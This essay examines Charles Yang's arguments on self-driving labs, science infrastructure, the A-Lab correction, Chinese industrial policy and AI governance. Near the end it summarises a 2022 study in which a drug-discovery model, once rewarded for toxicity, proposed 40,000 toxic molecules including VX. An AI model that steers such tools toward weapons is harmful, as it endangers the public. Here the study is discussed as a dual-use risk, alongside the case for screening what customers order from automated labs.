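If such tools work widely, they will mostly eliminate the months of writing drivers that Yang's researchers complained about, and much of the case for the first requirement. The case for physical redesign would remain, because racks still jam and samples still spill at the A-Lab, and the robots can't always recover by themselves. When they can't, the system alerts a graduate student, who may be asleep, to log in and try to fix the problem.

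Andrew Carroll, who did a doctorate in plant biology, has a broader objection. He expects automation to advance one task at a time, beginning with tests that laboratories run in huge numbers. Most lab tasks are not done at that scale. As a new student, he once bought a fresh coconut, cracked it open in the lab and filtered the water, which contains substances that help damaged plant cells recover. He predicts that robots will take over the many rare, fiddly jobs like this only around the time they can do plumbing or repair cars. He says he is predicting the order of events, not what AI can never do.

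Yang already conceded part of this in his 2024 memo. He recommended self-driving labs where there are a great many possible recipes and no good theory or simulation to choose between them, and where robots can make and measure samples quickly or cheaply. Those criteria exclude cracking coconuts. The two disagree more about how much other work could become suitable. Better instruments could let robots make some awkward measurements, but they would do little for a procedure that a scientist performs only once. The market for automation-native instruments may therefore be smaller than the total amount of laboratory work would suggest.

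### The A-Lab correction

Even when robots can do the work, someone has to establish what they have made. The A-Lab is the best-known example, and Yang's 2024 memo named it as a prototype that deserved steady federal funding. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) had introduced it in Nature two months earlier, and its abstract reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempted in 17 days of continuous operation.

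Outside researchers questioned whether the compounds had been correctly identified and whether they were new. The lab had identified its products by comparing their X-ray diffraction patterns with those expected from known or predicted structures. Different structures can give very similar patterns, so a good match may not show which one is in the sample. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged the concerns. People then rechecked the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive, according to a summary of the correction. The team also explained that "new" had meant new to the lab's prediction system, not necessarily to science.

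Most of the results held up, which is respectable for an early system, but the claim of novelty in the paper's title held up less well. Yang had argued in his memo that robots make experiments more reproducible because they follow code and don't forget to write down details. That is a real benefit, but a robot can also reliably repeat a wrong identification. Open data, his first requirement for instruments, would at least let outsiders examine the original patterns, though it would not provide the people to do so.

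### The AI for Science Fellowship

Yang's most recent project is the AI for Science Fellowship, which is meant to place AI engineers in the national labs for a year to work on Genesis Mission projects. Horizon announced the fellowship in July 2026 with Renaissance Philanthropy, SeedAI and Fulcrum Science. Yang was looking for people who had trained or developed AI models in the private sector. Applications closed on 31 July.

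He told Horizon that, while he was at DOE, the directors of the national labs had made clear to him that they were sometimes short of computing power, data and money, but that their greatest shortage was of skilled AI staff with industry experience. This evidence is second-hand, and he offered it in an interview intended to attract applicants. It also seems at odds with his 2024 and 2025 proposals, which asked for money because the labs' self-driving projects had no steady funding. Both claims can be true, since a lab with a supercomputer but no robots might be short of AI engineers in one building and equipment money in another. The large federal commitments since then have probably made the staff shortage relatively worse.

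A one-year fellowship can bring in recent knowledge from industry, but it does not make a permanent job at a lab more attractive to someone an AI company also wants to hire. Yang seems aware of this, as the people he encouraged to apply included "post-economic" engineers, meaning those rich enough not to need the salary.

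## Arguments about AI, scientific progress and industrial policy

Yang's proposals for labs and instruments are based on a wider argument about how AI changes science, developed mostly in two newsletters. From March 2024 to June 2025, he wrote in Rough Drafts about whatever interested him, including Deng Xiaoping, electric cars, the US Navy's first nuclear submarine, dating apps and his two years at DOE. The other, The Republic of Science, is closer in subject to ML4Sci, his student newsletter, but deals more with equipment and funding than with models. It shares its name with a 1962 essay by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that science advances best when scientists choose their own problems.

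### Cheap ideas and scarce tests

Yang makes the argument most fully in *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay in The Republic of Science based loosely on a talk at Johns Hopkins University's business school. He starts from the premise that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are making hypotheses easier to generate, while verifying them by testing ideas or materials in the physical world remains slow and expensive. If both are true, a country's scientific progress will depend less on how many ideas its scientists have and more on how many they can test.

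Astronomy and particle physics already have more hypotheses than their telescopes and accelerators can test, so researchers hold long planning exercises to agree on what to build next. Yang expects that as AI improves, other experimental sciences will reach the same position.

His next premise is that markets build too little shared scientific infrastructure because it is expensive. Some microscopes cost tens of millions of dollars, and a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays, can cost a billion. Once such a machine is built, serving one more user costs little, but no single university would keep it busy. Yang calls it a "classic club good", the economists' term for something many people can share but an owner can restrict, like a members' swimming pool. If a $20 million microscope were worth $2 million to each of fifteen universities, they would gain $30 million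 in total, but none would buy it alone.

Yang concludes that public agencies and philanthropists should consider moving money from individual scientists' grants to infrastructure, though he doesn't say how much. He adds that infrastructure is less risky for taxpayers, because scientists can use it to test many hypotheses and its value doesn't depend on any one of them being right.

The argument has two weak points. First, Yang describes testing capacity as "rival", meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else, which fits poorly with calling it a club good. If AI sends facilities so many requests that they run day and night, a company could more easily cover its costs by selling time on them. Second, investors are already paying for some testing capacity. Latent Space's *It's Time to Science* lists investments of $300 million in Periodic Labs and $350 million in Lila Sciences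 within about six months. Those companies are building mainly for their own searches, and their combined $650 million wouldn't pay for a billion-dollar synchrotron. Yang's premise is therefore stronger for the largest facilities than for the mid-sized automated labs he asked DOE to fund.

The claim about safer bets also depends on the facility, since a good microscope can serve thousands of unrelated projects and a particle collider can't. The physicists whose planning Yang admires choose their machines partly by deciding which hypotheses look most promising.

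His emphasis on testing goes back at least to 2025. In April of that year he appeared on AI Summer, a podcast hosted by Dean Ball and Timothy Lee. According to the description of the episode, *Charles Yang on AI and Science* (2025), he had worked on robotic labs as well as models. His essay for IFP that August was about the gap between designing a material with AI and validating it in the real world.

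### More proposals or better ones

An invented example shows when the argument works. A lab can test 100 candidate materials a day. An AI model proposes 10,000 a day, of which one in 1,000 would work. The lab's results follow from a simple product:

successes per day = tests per day × share of tested candidates that work

If the lab picks candidates at random, it can expect 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 successes a day, or one every ten days. In the table, only one thing changes at a time.

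| Change | Proposals a day | Tests a day | Tested candidates that work | Expected successes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Twice as many proposals | 20,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Twice as much testing | 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Better choice of tests | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

Yang argues that doubling the number of proposals achieves nothing, because the lab still tests only 100 of them. But a model that can identify which candidates are worth testing raises the number of successes tenfold without new equipment. With such a model, a longer list may help, since the best 100 of 20,000 candidates are likely to be better than the best 100 of 10,000.

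Choosing better tests can reduce the need for labs or increase it. A company that wants one good battery material would need about 100 tests instead of 1,000, and could manage with a smaller lab. A government that wants as many discoveries as possible would get ten times as many from each test, so a second lab would be a better investment than before.

AI is improving quickly at this kind of choice. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the invented lab, the same gain would make 100 tests as useful as 230.

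All the TasteVal experiments, however, ran on computers. A materials lab has to wait for furnaces and clean up spills, and its measurements can be misleading, as the A-Lab's X-ray patterns were. Yang's essay gives too little weight to choosing which experiments to run, but nobody yet knows how many physical experiments better choices will save.

### Tools, data and institutions

Yang wants new kinds of instruments as well as more capacity, because new instruments can let scientists observe things they could not before. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that new tools cause scientific revolutions more often than new concepts do. Dyson blamed Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* for teaching a generation the opposite based on one example, quantum mechanics. This criticism is unfair to Kuhn, who also wrote at length about Copernicus and Lavoisier.

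Besides quantum mechanics, Dyson counted six major revolutions driven by concepts and about twenty driven by tools in the last five hundred years. The count depends on what qualifies as a revolution, and the tool is often hard to separate from the concept. X-ray crystallography helped reveal the structure of DNA, but scientists first needed a theory of how crystals scatter X-rays.

Yang cites Warren Weaver as a funder who understood tools. Weaver directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme from 1932 and helped biologists get new instruments for studying molecules. Yang's more recent examples include Eric Schmidt's donations for a new collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and for several observatories. Funding instruments appeals to philanthropists because they don't have to guess which scientist's idea will turn out to be right.

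The LessWrong essay *what would it take for ai to discover penicillin* credits Yang with the point about tools and uses it to question autonomous labs. An autonomous lab can find only what some combination of its own instruments can make and measure. The essay compares this to searching carefully under ten streetlights when the missing object may lie somewhere that needs a new one. This is a serious objection for anyone who expects self-driving labs to make every kind of discovery, but less so for Yang, who also calls for new tools.

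On a rival view, the main constraints are scattered data, training that keeps AI specialists and scientists apart, and careers that reward researchers' own papers over shared work. AlphaFold is evidence for both views. Experimenters needed expensive instruments to work out the protein structures it learned from, but they also had to deposit their results in one public archive. If they had kept the structures to themselves, the instruments would have been of little use to AlphaFold's developers.

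Yang counts that archive, the Protein Data Bank, as science infrastructure, along with the Human Genome Project. His definition therefore includes much of the rival view, which makes his claim less distinctive. If infrastructure includes shared data and the agreements that keep it shared, then more microscopes are only part of the answer. His complaint about priorities is more convincing. He argues that people who study how to improve science rely too much on counting papers and patents. They discuss ways to reform grant review, such as "golden tickets" that let one reviewer push through a proposal, far more than they discuss DOE's shared facilities.

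### "Crack math but not science"

In *AI for Science!*, Schneider (2026) interviewed Yang for the podcast ChinaTalk on 17 June. The show notes list "why AI will crack math but not science" as a topic. This phrase is safer to read as the programme's summary than as Yang's forecast, because the notes describe him in the third person and do not attribute it to him, and his infrastructure essay does not mention mathematics.

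The notes contain other inaccuracies. They describe Mendel's pea experiments as "sitting ignored for 60 years", but Mendel published in 1866 and botanists rediscovered the work in 1900. They also list three winners of the Nobel Prize for the Higgs boson, but only two men shared it.

The half about mathematics soon looked right. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI model, and was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, as it reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong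 writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

"Not science" is too strong if it means that AI can't contribute. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that Swedish radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it. But establishing this took a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, and the researchers had to wait to see who developed cancer between screenings. The 12 per cent reduction in cancers found between screenings was not statistically significant. The contrast with a proof certified in a day fits Yang's argument well, because mathematics is the field where AI has made it easier to test ideas as well as generate them.

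Mendel's case supports Yang's argument less well. Mendel had a good hypothesis and tested it over years of growing peas, but biologists still paid little attention. A better instrument would not necessarily have changed that. The problem may recur in mathematics, where Alpöge's original proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. A computer can certify such a proof, but mathematicians still have to understand it before they can use its ideas elsewhere.

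### China and industrial policy

Yang warns that the United States could keep its lead in AI models and still fall behind in science, because it can't test enough of what the models generate. He thinks China better understands the value of scientific facilities, and says Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers have done some of the best economic analysis of US national labs. He writes that China is building more than 90 very large facilities and more than tripled its spending on scientific capital assets between 2015 and 2024.

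Both figures come from Yang's essay, and neither shows that China is ahead. A threefold rise over nine years is growth of about 13 per cent a year. China's economy roughly doubled in nominal terms over the same period, so spending relative to the economy rose by about half. Yang gives no comparable American figure. A count of construction projects also does not measure how well the finished machines work or who may use them. The figures support the claim that China is investing heavily, but better evidence is needed to show that it can test more ideas than the United States.

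His interest in China predates this argument and extends well beyond science. American Affairs, a policy journal, lists him as executive director of the Center for Industrial Strategy, which he calls "my organization" and seems to have founded. In 2025 the centre launched a fellowship named after William Knudsen, the General Motors president who helped run American war production in the 1940s. Fellows attend reading groups and lectures on how governments have shaped industries. Yang justifies the fellowship by arguing that several programmes bring AI specialists into government, but none trains engineers in politics.

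Yang and Kelvin Yu make the historical case for such training in *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture*, published in American Affairs. They begin with the reformers of the late nineteenth century, who bought Western ships and guns but wanted to leave Chinese institutions as they were. One arsenal took years to produce Remington rifles, which then cost more than imported ones. Japan had reformed its government, army and banks, and in 1894 it captured or destroyed most of China's best fleet, which was about as large as the whole Japanese navy. China lost the war the next year.

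In their account, Deng Xiaoping succeeded from 1978, where earlier reformers had failed, because he was a party insider who could make new ideas sound orthodox. He called scientists "laborers of the mind", which gave them a respectable place in a workers' state. After touring Japanese factories, he presented their methods as "management techniques" rather than a foreign way of life. He described the special economic zones, where foreign investors could operate under looser rules, as experiments that the party could always reverse.

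Yang and Yu want the United States to learn from this history by putting more technically trained people in government, studying other countries without embarrassment and finding a political language for industrial progress. In their main comparison, they write that nearly 40 per cent of China's Central Committee has a technical background, while only three members of Congress have doctorates in science or engineering. A technical background is a much lower standard than a doctorate, so the real gap must be smaller than these figures suggest.

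Yang returned to the subject in *The Engineering State* (American Affairs, 2025), a review of Dan Wang's book *Breakneck*. Wang calls China an "engineering state" that builds its way out of problems and the United States a "lawyerly society" that responds to them with more procedure. Yang, who once waited nine months for lawyers to approve an online form, largely agrees. But he points out that lawyers dominated American government throughout the country's industrial rise, so they can't be the whole reason it builds less now. He defends Wang's contrast more as a useful prompt for American leaders than as a rigorous analysis.

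Yang does not want to copy China's methods. He repeats Wang's account of a party secretary in Shandong who decided to meet population quotas by allowing no births for a hundred days, and he credits American civil liberties with preventing such coercion.

Yang bases his policy proposal on China's industrial clusters, where suppliers, factories and skilled workers are close together. The 45X tax credit, which he had worked on at DOE, pays the same rate wherever in the United States a company makes an eligible product. Yang would let federal agencies designate a zone for each technology, where manufacturers would receive larger credits for longer. He would also add gas turbines and rare-earth magnets to the list of eligible products. He argues that this would avoid the bureaucracy of grants, and that the credit is cheap at about $4 billion a year.

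Both advantages would shrink under his plan, because larger credits cost more and every state will lobby for a zone once an agency has to choose them. The agency would need criteria and a defensible process, much as DOE did when it allocated the 48C credits.

A production credit also can't protect a company from a collapse in prices. *Demand-Side Financing for Critical Minerals*, Yang's 2025 proposal, addresses this problem. Suppose a refiner spends $19 to produce a kilogram of a mineral and the market price falls to $14. A credit worth a tenth of its costs returns $1.90 a kilogram, so the refiner still loses $3.10. If the government also guarantees a price of $20, the refiner makes $2.90. Taxpayers then pay $7.90 a kilogram for the credit and the guarantee together, more than half the market price, for as long as the slump lasts.

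The reasoning resembles his case for science infrastructure. In both, the country would benefit from something that is too risky or expensive for one company, so the government should bear some of the cost. The mineral price guarantee is harder to defend as a use of public money because its cost depends on what foreign producers do, while a synchrotron has a budget and remains useful to many people.

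### AI risk and governance

Yang told Horizon that he had always seen AI for science as one of the most exciting "unqualified goods" that could come from advanced AI. He said this while recruiting for the fellowship, and may not have meant it as a considered judgement about risk. But he does not appear to have published any sustained discussion of catastrophic risk from AI or of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

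The titles of two of Yang's posts in Rough Drafts suggest other concerns. "Synthetic AI Data as Industrial Pollution", from October 2024, has a subtitle about AI, the internet and "us". "Everyday AI", from April 2025, has a subtitle that mentions a bubble and a national capability. Neither title suggests a concern about AI escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. Weapons have come up in his work, since the FASST consultation covered them.

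Yang's public views on governance mostly concern who governs. In his review of *Breakneck*, he doubts that a lawyer such as Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, can fully grasp the technical limits of AI chips, and he would rather teach engineers how the federal bureaucracy works. More technical knowledge would probably help an agency assess a dangerous model, but it would not settle what the agency should forbid or how much risk the public should accept in return for faster research.

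One argument against treating faster science as an unqualified good is that the same knowledge can often be used to help or to harm. A biologist who learns which changes help a virus escape the immune system could use that knowledge to design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an AI model that searched for new drugs and penalised toxicity. When they rewarded toxicity instead, the model proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more toxic.

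They did not make any of the molecules. If, as Yang argues, ideas are easy to generate and tests are scarce, the scarcity also holds back people who want to do harm. Someone with a list of 40,000 possible poisons still needs a laboratory, ingredients and skill to find out which ones work. Automated labs that anyone could use over the internet would weaken that protection unless their operators checked what customers ordered.

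The risk of misuse varies widely among the facilities Yang wants. A terrorist would have little use for an X-ray source for studying battery materials, but much more for a robotic lab that can grow and alter microbes. Public ownership could make safeguards easier, because the national labs already review outside researchers' proposals before giving them time on an instrument and could check for misuse at the same stage. A private lab that sells experiments by the hour has a commercial reason to keep such checks short.
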